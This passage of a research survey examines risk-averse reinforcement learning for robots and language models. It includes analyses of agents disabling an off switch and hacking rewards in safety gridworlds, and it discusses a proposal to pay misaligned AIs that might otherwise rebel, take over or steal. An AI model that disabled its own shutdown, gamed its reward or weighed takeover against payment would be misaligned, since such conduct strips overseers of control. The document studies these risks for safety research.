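R_MIN and R_MAX are the smallest and largest rewards in the task. D is the longest average time that any policy takes to finish. C measures how much control the agent has. It is the smallest difference that switching between two policies makes to the probability of a safe ending, measured from the state where the switch matters most. As the environment becomes more random, C shrinks and the penalty grows.

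The formula can give enormous penalties. In the yard as first described, with only its two routes, the rewards range from −1 to 99, D is 30 and C is 0.1. The penalty therefore comes to 30,000 points, when just over 105 was enough. The larger figure is the price of a guarantee that covers every possible reward in the same range. (The theorem also states that any smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe, which can't be true in general, because a robot whose safest route is also its shortest needs no penalty.)

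In practice, their agent estimates the penalty as it learns. Whenever it enters an unsafe state, it replaces the reward there with the lowest value it has seen or predicted so far minus the highest. This calculation leaves out C, but the penalty tends to grow as the agent has more accidents.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried fixed penalties between 0 and 5 points in a small grid with lava. Small penalties led to unsafe policies, large ones slowed learning, and the penalty their method learned was a good compromise. They also tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach goals among hazards, with ten training runs per method. The learned penalty led to far fewer failures than two constrained algorithms and TRPO with a collision penalty of only 1 point, but also to lower returns. The designers still had to mark the unsafe states, and the method treats all of them as equally bad,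 so breaking a vase counts the same as hitting a baby.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) addresses another weakness of hand-set penalties, that the agent may forget them. The paper studies deep Q-networks, which use a neural network to estimate the value of each action and learn from a limited memory of recent experience. Once an agent reliably avoids a catastrophe, examples of it disappear from the memory. The network's estimates for those states then drift, and the agent tries the dangerous action again. A larger penalty doesn't help, because the memory no longer contains any examples of it. A distributional critic's estimates of the low quantiles might drift in the same way, since an agent that has learned to be cautious stops falling.

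Their remedy is a second network, the *fear model*, which has a permanent store of dangerous states. Whenever a catastrophe occurs, the algorithm labels the last few states before it as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. The fear model learns to predict F(s), the probability that state s is dangerous, and the agent's learning target becomes

r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

where the maximum is over the next action a′ and λ is a *fear factor* that the designer chooses.

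This penalty is not potential-based, so it could change the best policy. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the original best policy visits dangerous states at most a fraction ε of the time, the new best policy loses at most λε in average reward per step. This is because the original policy would incur at most λε per step in fear penalties, and the new policy must do at least as well as that after its own penalties. With ε = 1%, the loss is at most 0.005 for λ = 0.5 and at most 0.4 for λ = 40.

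The bound is useful when the best policy is already safe but the agent has trouble learning it or sticking to it. A penalty can then make the trained agent safer without changing the task much. The bound is of very little use for the yard, where the best risk-neutral policy takes the ledge on every trip.

In a toy game, an agent earns more the higher it stands on a hill, but dies if it goes over the edge. Ordinary agents kept dying however long they trained, while agents with a fear factor of 40 stopped dying within 14 episodes. In a pole-balancing task, the fear model had to label the last 20 states before a failure, because 5 steps' warning left too little time to recover. In three Atari games, agents with a fear factor of 0.5 earned more than ordinary ones, but in one of these, *Seaquest*, they lost lives about as often. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agents may have found a way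 to trade lives for points. A designer would want to know this before relying on a penalty for safety.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Contrastive Risk Prediction* (2022) uses a similar penalty based on the predicted risk of an unsafe state, and derives a lower bound on the weight the penalty needs to keep the agent out of known unsafe states. The penalty comes from converting a constraint on total risk into a term in the reward.

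### Naming the unsafe states

Constrained methods can limit a separate cost signal, such as 1 point for every unsafe action. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) treats risk-averse objectives as an alternative to such limits, but notes that the two can be combined by limiting the CVaR of the cost.

In *WCSAC*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) do this with an extension of soft actor-critic, and use a two-step task to show why a limit on the average cost may not be enough. At each step, the agent can move, which earns 1 point of reward and 1 point of cost, or stay put, which earns neither. The limit on the total cost is 1.95. An agent that moves with probability 0.9 at each step meets the limit on average, with a cost of 1.8, but exceeds it in 81% of episodes. If the limit instead applies to the average cost over the worst half of episodes, the agent may move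 twice in at most 47.5% of all episodes.

The algorithm trains one critic for the reward and another for the distribution of the cost. The policy then maximises

reward value − κ × CVaR of the cost,

where κ rises whenever the estimated CVaR is above the limit and falls whenever it is below. The designer chooses the cost signal, the limit and α, and the algorithm works out the size of the penalty.

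Yang and colleagues assume that the cost is normally distributed, which makes its CVaR easy to calculate but can understate the risk of rare accidents. Suppose an accident costs 1 point and happens in 1% of episodes. The worst 1% of episodes then have an average cost of 1, but the normal formula gives 0.28, so the policy would seem to meet a limit of 0.5.

The most recent of these methods goes further and aims to rule out unsafe states altogether. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) gives the agent two controllers. A regular controller keeps the cost of the task low, and an emergency controller is meant to keep the system within a set of safe states that the designer has named. The emergency controller is designed for the worst choices the regular one could make, so its protection doesn't depend on the regular controller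 being cautious.

The emergency controller maximises the probability of staying safe in the long run. If d(s) is the probability that the next state is safe, the probability of surviving many steps depends on the product of these numbers along the way. A product is the exponential of a sum of logarithms, so the objective takes the form

E[exp(Σ log d(s_t))].

This has the same exponential form as the entropic measure, but here the exponential comes from multiplying survival probabilities, and the designer has no β for setting the degree of caution. For example, if the chance of leaving the safe set is 1% at each step, the chance of surviving 60 steps is 55%.

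The team tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid with three unsafe cells and on a simplified car-driving task, with 100 training runs each. The trained agents never entered an unsafe state in either task, while two existing safe-learning methods had high violation rates and reached the goal less often. However, the designers had included an emergency action called Shield, which blocks any move into an unsafe cell, so the agent only had to learn to use it. The other two methods had the same action but often failed to use it. The guarantee also doesn't cover training, when the agents still picked some actions at random.

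### Direct comparisons

*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) offers the closest comparison between caution that comes from the reward and caution that comes from a list of dangers. The agents first practise in a range of simulated environments, then must adapt to an unfamiliar one, such as one where the car is wider than any they have driven. Each agent learns a group of models that predict what its actions will do. To choose an action, it generates many sequences of actions, predicts a range of outcomes for each, and picks the sequence with the best score.

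In the ordinary version, the score is the average predicted reward. The method, CARL, has two cautious versions. *CARL (Reward)* averages only the worst half of the predicted rewards, much like CVaR at α = 0.5. *CARL (State)* uses the ordinary average but subtracts λ times the predicted probability of a catastrophe. It learns to predict this probability from labels supplied during practice. The table covers the hardest version of each task.

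| Task | Ordinary planning | CARL (Reward) | CARL (State) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a much longer pole | Return below both cautious versions | Return above 70 | Return above 70 |
| Turning a corner in a wider car | Hit the edge of the road in nearly every episode | Hit the edge in nearly every episode | Hit it much less often, and was the only one to complete the turn |
| Running with a disabled joint | Return near 1,200 | Return about 750 | Return about 1,400, with the fewest catastrophes |
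| Rotating two larger balls in a robotic hand | About the same as CARL (Reward) | About the same as ordinary planning | Highest return and fewest drops |

Caution based on low reward alone helped only in the pole task, where the cautious agents lasted longer but every agent still failed in nearly every episode. In the running task, it was worse than no caution. Zhang and colleagues conclude that caution based on reward was "insufficient" to keep the running robot's head off the ground.

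Part of the reason may be that catastrophes did not end the episode during practice, except in the task with the robotic hand. The planner could therefore learn that hitting its head slowed the robot down, but not that it would end all later reward. In the hand task, however, dropping a ball carried a large penalty and ended practice episodes, yet caution from low reward still led to more drops than ordinary planning over the full range of ball sizes.

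The comparison is limited because the team tried only one level of caution for the reward-based version, the worst half, and chose it by rule of thumb. CARL (State) also had more information, because someone had labelled the catastrophic states in every practice environment. Still, both versions used the same kind of model and planner, and the labels helped much more than pessimism about reward in three of the four tasks.

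*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018) compares reward shaping with a *safety layer*, a filter that corrects unsafe actions before the agent takes them. The researchers tried a series of shaping settings on a standard algorithm and used the best one as a baseline. Shaping improved the agent's return in a task with a moving ball, but it did not prevent violations of the safety limits. There were no violations with the safety layer. This is evidence against relying on shaping alone, but the experiment did not include a risk-averse agent.

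No published study seems to compare a risk-averse agent on an unshaped reward with a risk-neutral agent that has a carefully tuned safety penalty, although one could easily have been missed in such a large literature. The closest is Schneider and colleagues' small comparison with walking robots trained on rewards adjusted for caution.

When Markowitz and colleagues adjusted the accident penalty so that both kinds of agent had the same number of accidents, the risk-averse ones earned more. Both kinds had a penalty, so the result supports adding risk aversion to a tuned penalty but not removing the penalty.

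## What must the designer still supply?

Seres and colleagues say that their aircraft became cautious without domain knowledge. Three small examples from the yard show what the designer must still supply when using a risk-averse objective.

### Three cases in the yard

A robot can take a shortcut over a row of flowerpots, which always breaks them, or go around. Its reward doesn't depend on the flowerpots. The shortcut returns 6 points and the way round returns 5. Both returns are certain, so all four risk measures, like any other coherent measure, score them at 6 and 5, and the robot takes the shortcut and breaks the pots at every level of risk aversion.

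The second case is a harmless gamble, like the customer who tips at random. A visit to a new customer returns 0 or 14 points with equal probability, so its mean and standard deviation are both 7. An agent that subtracts half a standard deviation scores the visit at 3.5 and takes a guaranteed 5 points instead. An agent using CVaR refuses the visit if α is below 0.78, and one using the Wang distortion refuses it if ξ is below about −0.37. A designer could fix this by giving the robot 7 points for every visit, but only if they know this particular uncertainty is harmless.

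Making the robot more cautious does nothing for the flowerpots and makes it turn down more customers.

The third case is a ledge on which the wheels never slip. Driving along the edge returns 10 points, and keeping a metre away takes one more step and returns 9. If the robot always makes the same move in the same place and its critic is exact, every quantile of the return is 10 for the first route and 9 for the second. Risk aversion then changes nothing, and the robot drives along the edge. If the ledge later gets wet, the robot has no margin. Random exploration or errors in the critic could add some spread to the predicted returns and produce a margin, but the designer can't count on either.

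### Harm that the reward leaves out

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of tests around cases like the flowerpots. Each small grid has a reward, which the agent receives, and a performance score, which the agent never sees and which measures what the designers want. A grid poses a *robustness problem* if the two are identical and a *specification problem* if they differ.

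In one specification problem, a box blocks the way to a goal. The goal is worth 50 points and each step costs 1. The agent can push the box down, which is quicker, or go round and push it sideways, after which it could still be moved back. The hidden score subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. Suppose the quick way takes 5 steps and the careful way takes 7, so the visible returns are 45 and 43. If the quick way leaves the box in a corner, its hidden score is 35, while the careful way still scores 43.

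Leike and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, and both agents ignored whether the box could be moved back. Neither agent was risk-averse, although Rainbow does learn a return distribution. Risk aversion would have given them no reason to act differently, because nothing in the room happens by chance.

In some of the other grids, risk aversion could make matters worse. One has a tile that stops the agent half the time and holds it there until the episode ends, after 100 steps. The tile represents people who need to switch the agent off. A button disables the tile, and the designers want the agent to leave the button alone. At these odds, even a risk-neutral agent earns more by pressing the button. But suppose that the tile stops the agent only 1% of the time, that the direct route takes 6 steps, and that pressing the button adds 4. The direct route then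 returns 44 points, or −100 if the agent is stopped, for an average of 42.6. The route with the button always returns 40, so a risk-neutral agent takes the direct route. At ξ = −0.5, the direct route scores only 39.1, so a risk-averse agent presses the button and disables its off switch.

Another grid rewards the agent for every tomato plant that looks watered. Each plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step, but if the agent puts a bucket over its head, all the plants look watered. The bucket gives the highest reward and also removes the randomness, so a risk-averse agent has even more reason to use it.

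Leike and colleagues deliberately judge the agent by a score it can't see, though one could object that this is unfair. An agent loses reward when it handles a robustness problem badly, so it has an incentive to improve, but it has no incentive to correct a faulty reward.

Leike and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) give the example of a robot that should put a vase of flowers on a table without breaking the vase or spilling the water, and without a designer having to write a penalty for every possible mishap. They discuss general rules that might achieve this, such as penalising changes to the surroundings or actions that can't be undone. With these rules, the designer doesn't have to list every danger, but still has to decide which changes to measure and what to compare them with. If the comparison is with what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the agent may finish its task and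 then undo the result.

The problem persists in much more capable agents. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions of the grids to four language models without telling them the goal. In the box grid, the models' hidden scores were on average 6.4 to 9.5 points below their visible ones. The largest penalty in the original grid is 10, so the box must usually have ended up where it couldn't be moved back. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on the visible reward in other grids, the gap between the two scores widened.

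*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) tests language-model agents on similar grids. The agents get a one-bit warning but no description of what is dangerous. That is about the least a designer could supply, but a person or a detector still has to determine when to send the warning.

### Choosing how cautious to be

Even if the reward counts every loss, the designer still has to set the risk level. On the slippery ledge, the level at which the robot switches to the detour depends on how often it falls, so the designer needs some knowledge of the danger to choose a level in advance.

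Choi and colleagues let the user postpone this choice with their adjustable robot. The algorithm draws a random risk level for each training episode. The robot has to pass a series of waypoints in an office without hitting anything. It had either narrow sensors, which cover only an arc in front of it, or sparse ones, which cover one direction in ten all around it. They tested the trained agent in 50 new simulated environments, with 10 episodes in each.

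They also trained risk-neutral agents with an ordinary critic and a larger penalty for collisions. Each table entry gives average collisions per episode, then average return.

| Agent | Narrow sensors | Sparse sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable, CVaR at α = 0.25 | 0.67 / 404 | 0.19 / 488 |
| Adjustable, α = 0.5 | 0.59 / 451 | 0.29 / 512 |
| Adjustable, α = 0.75 | 0.81 / 452 | 0.42 / 508 |
| Adjustable, α = 1 (risk-neutral) | 1.15 / 459 | 0.55 / 505 |
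| Ordinary critic, penalty of 10 | 1.60 / 494 | 1.23 / 491 |
| Ordinary critic, penalty of 20 | 1.58 / 488 | 0.81 / 506 |

Lowering α from 1 to 0.25 cut collisions by about 40% with narrow sensors and 65% with sparse ones. It reduced the return by 12% with narrow sensors but only 3% with sparse ones. A designer could not have worked out those drops in return from the CVaR formula.

Choi and colleagues conclude that risk-averse distributional methods can work better than a larger penalty. The table only partly supports this. The adjustable agent already had fewer collisions when it was risk-neutral, so some of the improvement comes from its critic or from training on many risk levels. The penalty was also small, at most 20 points per collision in episodes that returned nearly 500, and they did not test a larger one, such as 100.

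On a real robot, an ordinary soft actor-critic agent had five collisions over two runs of a 54-metre course. The adjustable agent had none at α = 0.25 and one at α = 0.75. A separate agent trained only at α = 0.25 also avoided collisions, but it took 141 and 128 seconds, while the adjustable agent took 107 and 114 seconds at the same setting.

*Risk-Sensitive Robot Navigation* (2021), Naver Labs' account of its own project, explains why users might want an adjustable risk level. A robot should be very cautious around small children but can move fast in warehouse areas where only robots work. Someone has to know which of these places the robot is in. Groom and colleagues likewise assume that an operator or a separate planner supplies the risk level while their mobile arm is working. Naver Labs also leaves open which risk measure a robot should use.

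Learning the level from human behaviour doesn't remove the choice either. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to infer rewards from risk-averse demonstrators. With data from a risk-averse expert, the method did best when its designers gave it a risk-averse measure. It did much worse with a risk-neutral measure and failed to capture the expert's behaviour with a risk-seeking one.

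### Letting the agent adjust its own caution

Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2023), in *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, argue that the right level changes during a single trip, as a pilot is more careful landing in a storm than cruising in fair weather. Their drone weighs 27.5 grams and detects obstacles with four lasers. At each step it measures the spread of the lower half of its predicted returns:

V = the average of (Z_τ − Z_0.5)² over the quantiles up to the median.

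When V rises, the drone lowers its CVaR level α, and when V falls, it raises α again. (Schubert and colleagues instead let the novelty of a state set α, but only during training.)

The paper presents the rule as a running forecast that responds to each change in V. But the changes add up to the difference between the current V and the first one, so the rule amounts to a fixed curve:

α = 0.1 + 0.9/(1 + e^(2ηV − c)).

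The step size η is set by the designers to 0.5, and c depends on the starting weights and the first value of V. If c is 4, α is 0.98 at V = 0, 0.55 at V = 4 and 0.12 at V = 8. The designer has therefore replaced one number with a curve that depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies V by 100, which would keep the drone at its most cautious setting nearly all the time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they fixed η in advance and suggest optimising it.

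The adaptive rule did well in simulation. With 2 obstacles, every setting succeeded on 84% to 88% of courses. The table gives the results for 100 courses with 12 obstacles.

| Risk level | Reached the goal | Collided | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 59% | 17% | 18.5 s |
| α = 0.25 | 67% | 25% | 13.2 s |
| α = 0.5 | 66% | 28% | 9.5 s |
| α = 1 | 57% | 41% | 8.1 s |
| Adaptive | 70% | 15% | 11.8 s |

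The most cautious fixed setting often ran out of time, and the risk-neutral one often crashed. In 15 real flights each, the risk-neutral drone collided five times, while the adaptive drone and the drone with α = 0.1 never did. The adaptive drone arrived 2 to 4 seconds sooner on average than the one with α = 0.1. Liu and colleagues conclude that the most effective level varies from state to state. The results fit that conclusion, but the adaptive setting's lead of 3 percentage points over the best fixed level on 100 courses could easily be chance.

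A 2026 retest by Zhang and colleagues was less favourable to the adaptive rule. They used the same simulated boat that had crashed far more often at α = 0.25. In the hardest setting, the rule succeeded 65% of the time with an average return of −13, while risk-neutral choices by the same agent succeeded 73% of the time with an average return of 48. In a version of the drone task, the rule succeeded 69% of the time and the best fixed level 70%. A simpler rule, which sets α by the distance to the nearest obstacle, did about as well as risk-neutral choices on the boat but worse than the best fixed level on the drone.

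Their own method scores each action by the worst weighted average of its quantiles instead of choosing α. The weights can be any whose Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal weights is at most ρ. The best ρ still depended on the task, and the team used separate validation courses to pick 0.005 for the boat and 0.0001 for the drone.

For small ρ, the score is roughly the mean minus √(2ρ) standard deviations. The two values of ρ therefore subtract about 0.1 and 0.014 standard deviations, which is very little caution. In the hardest boat setting, the same network succeeded 87% of the time with this caution and 83% with risk-neutral choices. On the drone, the caution made almost no difference. Most of the method's advantage over the ordinary agents came from how it trained the network.

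In *DiffCVaR* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), the policy learns a separate risk level and safety margin for each nearby obstacle. A safety filter then adjusts the robot's chosen movement to satisfy them. In a simulated crowd of 20 moving obstacles, the robot reached its goal 97.0% of the time. This rate fell to 92.0% with fixed risk levels, 85.4% with fixed margins, and 80.4% without the filter.

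The designers wrote the formula for a safe distance, gave the filter the exact probabilities of the obstacles' movements, set limits on the margins, and chose a reward of 20 points for arriving and a penalty of 20 for colliding. They also chose the total risk, 0.5, that the policy may divide among the obstacles at each step. This is so high that the paper's safety guarantee is weak. Even the paper's tighter bound guarantees only about an 11% probability of staying safe for one second. The robot was much safer than that in the tests, so the guarantee doesn't explain the high success rate.

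### Scenarios, sensors and time

A risk-averse agent can learn to avoid a hazard only if its training includes something similar, so the designer has to notice which hazards are missing. Liu and colleagues varied the number, shape and position of the obstacles in training, and added more once the drone succeeded 80% of the time. They then built a U-shaped obstacle in the real test area, and the drone got stuck in its corner at every risk level they tried. They think such shapes were rare in training and suggest generating more of them.

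Designers also decide what the agent observes. Naver Labs found the number of collisions in simulation disappointing and partly blamed cheap, sparse sensors, which no risk level can make up for. In the crowd experiment, an ordinary agent without a safety filter succeeded 58.2% of the time. An agent using the network that Wang and colleagues designed to track how obstacles move relative to the robot succeeded 80.4% of the time, also without the filter. That improvement is larger than the one from adding the filter. Patel and Ruszczyński went further with their underwater robot by leaving its route-finding to an exact search algorithm and describing each situation to the robot with hand-designed features.

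Many rewards also include terms for smooth movement. Choi and colleagues multiply the reward for progress by 1.2 when the robot is hardly turning, and Wang and colleagues penalise turning and reversing. Seres and colleagues penalised jerky control when training both their risk-neutral and risk-averse aircraft agents. Such a penalty can produce behaviour that looks like caution, because it discourages all hard pulls, including those near a stall. It can't by itself explain the difference between the two agents, since both were trained with it, but it may have contributed to the gentle flying that Seres and colleagues observed.

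Discounting limits how far ahead any of these agents can be cautious. Four of the teams used the same factor, 0.99 per step, but their steps have different lengths. A loss is discounted to 37% of its size when it is 1 second away for the aircraft, about 3 seconds for the mobile arm, 10 for the drone and 15 for the wheeled robot. The designer therefore sets how far ahead the agent can be cautious, even by copying the usual factor without considering the length of a step.

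### Knowing what is dangerous and knowing what is bad

Choi and colleagues gave their robot a 10-point penalty for a collision. They did not tell it which doorways are tight, how fast it can safely take a corner or how much room to leave beside a wall. The robot learned these things from its collisions, so a designer does not have to supply this knowledge of dangerous states.

A risk-neutral agent also saves the designer much of the work of identifying dangerous states, because it learns from the same collisions which states tend to lead to them. Risk aversion adds a wider margin around those states, so the designer doesn't have to specify one. Liu and colleagues still specified a margin by deducting points for every step their drone spends within 20 centimetres of an obstacle, in addition to the 25 points it loses for a collision. They didn't test the drone without this term, so the experiment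 can't show whether the adaptive rule alone would have kept it at a safe distance.

The designer must still decide what counts as a loss, for example that collisions are bad and how bad they are. Naver Labs wonders whether a flat 10-point penalty was the right choice, since a hard collision is worse than a light one. A robot with that reward has no reason to prefer brushing against a chair to running into a person, and lowering α wouldn't give it one.

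For the aircraft, the designers had to decide that missing the commanded angles counts as a loss, though they did not have to specify the angle at which the wing stalls. The published formula would deduct no points from an aircraft that sank towards the ground while holding exactly the commanded pitch, roll and sideslip. If the aircraft did this every time, a risk-averse agent would have no more reason to avoid it than a risk-neutral one, unless the designers added a penalty for losing height or hitting the ground.

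## Does a risk-averse objective make language models more careful?

A robot's designer decides what counts as a loss by writing a reward function. For a language model, a separate reward model usually learns this from people's judgements, so a risk-averse language model avoids whatever the reward model scores badly. Some researchers keep those scores and make the objective risk-averse. Others train the language model directly to dislike gambling with its own money, hoping that it will then also not risk defying its developers.

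### One answer as an episode

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) treats each answer as an episode. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The reward is zero until the answer is finished. The whole text then gets one score, which is the return apart from discounting.

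In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the score comes from a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the same language model before this stage of training.

Adding a token to a text always has the same result, so the environment adds no randomness of the kind a robot faces from wind or a slipping wheel. The return varies because prompts differ and because the model picks its tokens partly at random. The reward model gives each answer a single score with no estimate of its reliability, so the spread of returns doesn't include the reward model's errors. If the reward model overrates an unfamiliar kind of answer, a risk-averse objective gives the language model no reason to avoid it.

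### Training on the worst answers

Chaudhary and colleagues' method, RA-RLHF, leaves the reward unchanged and maximises CVaR. To avoid blindness to success, the algorithm first trains the model on every answer in a batch, then gradually narrows training to the worst answers. The model has also been fine-tuned beforehand on positive or harmless text, so it already produces some good answers to learn from.

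The experiments tested the risk-averse objective on two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. The models had to continue film reviews positively and online comments without toxicity. Standard classifiers scored the continuations for sentiment and toxicity. The main baselines were ordinary RLHF and fine-tuning on good examples alone.

RA-RLHF's advantage over ordinary RLHF was largest on the most negative and toxic prompts, but Chaudhary and colleagues report that it also earned a higher average reward across all prompts. This presumably means that ordinary RLHF had not reached its optimum, or had given up some reward to stay closer to the reference model.

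The sample texts show what kind of writing scores well. One prompt is a review that calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and breaks off at "The acting". RA-RLHF continued that it "was fantastic" and that the reviewer would watch the film over and over. This scored 0.69, against −1.50 for the RLHF version. The continuation counts as a success because the task was to make reviews positive, but it isn't careful writing. RA-RLHF looks more careful on the other task. When a comment began by calling something stupid and unthinking, the RLHF model added more insults, while the RA-RLHF model asked for the decision to be fixed.

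In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure the trade-offs of caution. They trained a small model with RA-RLHF at several values of α, with five runs at each value. Each pair in the table shows the average score of the worst 20% of answers, then that of the worst 80%, which is close to an overall average. Higher is better for all scores. The harmlessness score comes from a model that rates answers in 19 categories of harm.

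| Training | Harmlessness | Positive reviews | Avoiding toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 / −2.38 | 0.52 / 0.57 | −0.460 / −0.400 |
| RA-RLHF, α = 0.9 | 5.57 / 8.74 | 0.29 / 0.89 | −0.292 / −0.094 |
| RA-RLHF, α = 0.1 | 8.48 / 9.14 | 0.66 / 0.79 | −0.105 / −0.086 |

Cautious training improved the worst fifth of answers on all three tasks. It lowered the near-average score only for film reviews, from 0.89 to 0.79, but those runs varied so much that the drop could be chance. On harmlessness, the cautious model was better on both measures. The comparison does not include ordinary RLHF, and the closest setting it tested was α = 0.9.

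The film reviews also show that the average can improve while the worst cases get worse. Training at α = 0.9 raised the near-average score from 0.57 to 0.89, but the score for the worst fifth of reviews fell from 0.52 to 0.29, below its level before any training.

Liu and colleagues then trained a single model that takes α as an input, like the robot whose caution users could adjust. At α = 0.2, a level not used in its training, it scored 8.54 on harmlessness, compared with 8.58 for a model trained only for that level. An untrained model with the risk level stated in its prompt scored 0.98. The main experiments used a tiny model, with 70 million parameters, but the team repeated them on models with up to 8 billion. The graders are imperfect, and Liu and colleagues warn that a model trained against a learned score may improve only superficially.

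### Bad prompts and uncertain answers

The two teams define the objective differently. Chaudhary and colleagues take the worst answers across a batch of many prompts. If a tenth of the prompts are hostile and always produce the worst scores, then at α = 0.1 the model learns only from those, and a rare bad answer to a polite question never counts. Liu and colleagues take the worst answers to each prompt and average over prompts, so the worst answers to every prompt count.

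That fixes one problem but can remove a useful kind of caution. In one test from *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a model had to fill in a film's "initial exhibition date". The film had a festival premiere, a cinema release and an online showing, and the form didn't define the term. The model entered a date when it should have asked which one was meant. Across 91 such prompts and four models, only 13.7% of responses recognised the conflict or missing information and dealt with it properly.

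Suppose a guess is right 70% of the time and scores 2 if right and −2 if wrong, while asking always scores 0.5. Guessing averages 0.8, so a risk-neutral model guesses. If the objective instead averages the worst half of scores across a whole batch of such prompts (α = 0.5), guessing scores −0.4 and the model learns to ask. But if the risk measure applies to each prompt separately, a model that always gives the same guess to the same prompt gets the same score every time, either 2 or −2. The average across prompts is still 0.8, so the model keeps guessing. The per-prompt measure doesn't capture the model's uncertainty about which guesses are wrong.

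Both versions need a reward model that can detect a wrong date. The reward model might also give the question a lower score. Bao and colleagues point out that ordinary evaluations can treat a request for missing information as unhelpful.

### Other methods called risk-averse

Bao and colleagues mention two risk-averse training methods for language models. For the first, ICVaR-RLHF, they cite theoretical work by Chen and colleagues on iterated CVaR, a nested risk measure. They call the second "Risk-Averse DPO". *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) adjusts the language model directly, without a separate reward model, to make answers people preferred more likely relative to answers they rejected. However, the paper they cite for this method, the RA-RLHF paper, uses ordinary reinforcement learning instead.

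There is a risk-averse version of DPO, in Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*. Its risk is drift from the reference model. At each position t in an answer, the method compares the probabilities that the two models give to every possible next token z, and adds up

D = Σ_t Φ[log(π_ref(z)/π(z))],

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference, and Φ is a risk measure such as CVaR or the entropic one. The loss includes the difference between D for the preferred answer and D for the rejected one. On film reviews and two sets of general requests, Zhang and colleagues report a better balance between following people's preferences and staying close to the reference. This is evidence about drift, which is only a good stand-in for harm if the reference model was harmless to begin with. A model that keeps giving the reference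 model's bad medical advice has taken no risk by this measure.

Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Frictive Policy Optimization for LLMs*, also call their method risk-sensitive. They let a model clarify, verify, challenge, redirect or refuse, and they subtract a penalty for problems such as safety hazards, contradictions and misplaced confidence. The objective is still an average, so the caution comes from the penalty, which is reward design by the definitions used for robots.

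### Paying an AI that dislikes gambles

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, makes a different case for risk aversion. It supposes that an AI has a goal its developers did not intend, such as making paperclips. The AI has little to lose by rebelling, because its developers would retrain it or shut it down if it pursued the goal openly. They could give it something to lose by paying it for its work and, after some vetting, letting it spend the money as it likes.

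If the AI is risk-neutral and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, the payment has to exceed half the universe. A risk-averse AI is far cheaper. Thornley and MacAskill recommend an exponential utility, the idea behind the entropic measure:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

Here w is the AI's own wealth in dollars, counting what it owns and the present value of what it expects to be paid. Suppose a successful rebellion brings practically unlimited wealth, with a utility of 1, and a failed one leaves the AI with nothing. Suppose also that the AI sees only a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay it x dollars. It cooperates if

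0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which means that x has to exceed 100 ln 51, or about $393. Spread over time at a discount rate of 10% a year, this comes to around 10 cents a day.

Since the utility never exceeds 1, no offer is large enough if the AI thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. Forethought accepts that the scheme would probably fail with extremely powerful AIs. It hopes that weaker ones, which come first, would accept payment to reveal their real goals and help with safety research.

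More risk aversion can make an AI steal, because a small theft can be safer than cooperating. Suppose the AI can steal $10 with a 99% chance of success, or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. With the utility above and a coefficient of 0.01, the theft is worth 0.09 and cooperation 0.50, so the AI cooperates. With a coefficient of 0.1, the theft is worth 0.63 and cooperation 0.51, so the AI steals.

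An agent with exponential utility that refuses each of many independent gambles on its own also refuses the whole set. An agent with another kind of risk aversion may refuse each gamble but accept all of them together, as in the task with three bold or steady decisions. That would give many copies of an AI a reason to agree to gamble.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter also objected that the scheme removes warning shots, since the AI would rebel only once nobody could stop it. The reply was that an AI paid to reveal convincing evidence of its misalignment would provide a similar warning without the damage. That seems right if people believe the evidence, but they may dismiss a paid confession more easily than a failed takeover.

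The larger difficulty is that developers can train an AI on bets of a few hundred dollars but not on real chances to seize power, so its risk aversion has to carry over from the small bets to the real chances.

### Writing the disposition down

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) were the first to test this, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on low-stakes gambles and then offered it gambles with astronomical stakes. According to Forethought, the risk aversion carried over substantially but imperfectly.

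Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, used a less direct method. They wrote a *constitution*, a list of first-person statements describing the agent's character. It includes the utility formula and statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They made twelve versions, which differed in phrasing, the number of worked examples, and whether they listed values of the utility function.

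Training uses two copies of the same model. The teacher has the constitution in its prompt and never changes. The student, which doesn't see the constitution, responds to 960 open-ended situations involving personal finance, computing budgets, charity grants and similar matters. For each response, the teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write the same tokens, and the student shifts towards the teacher's probabilities. The team left out menus of bets with numerical odds so that this format would be new to the student in the tests.

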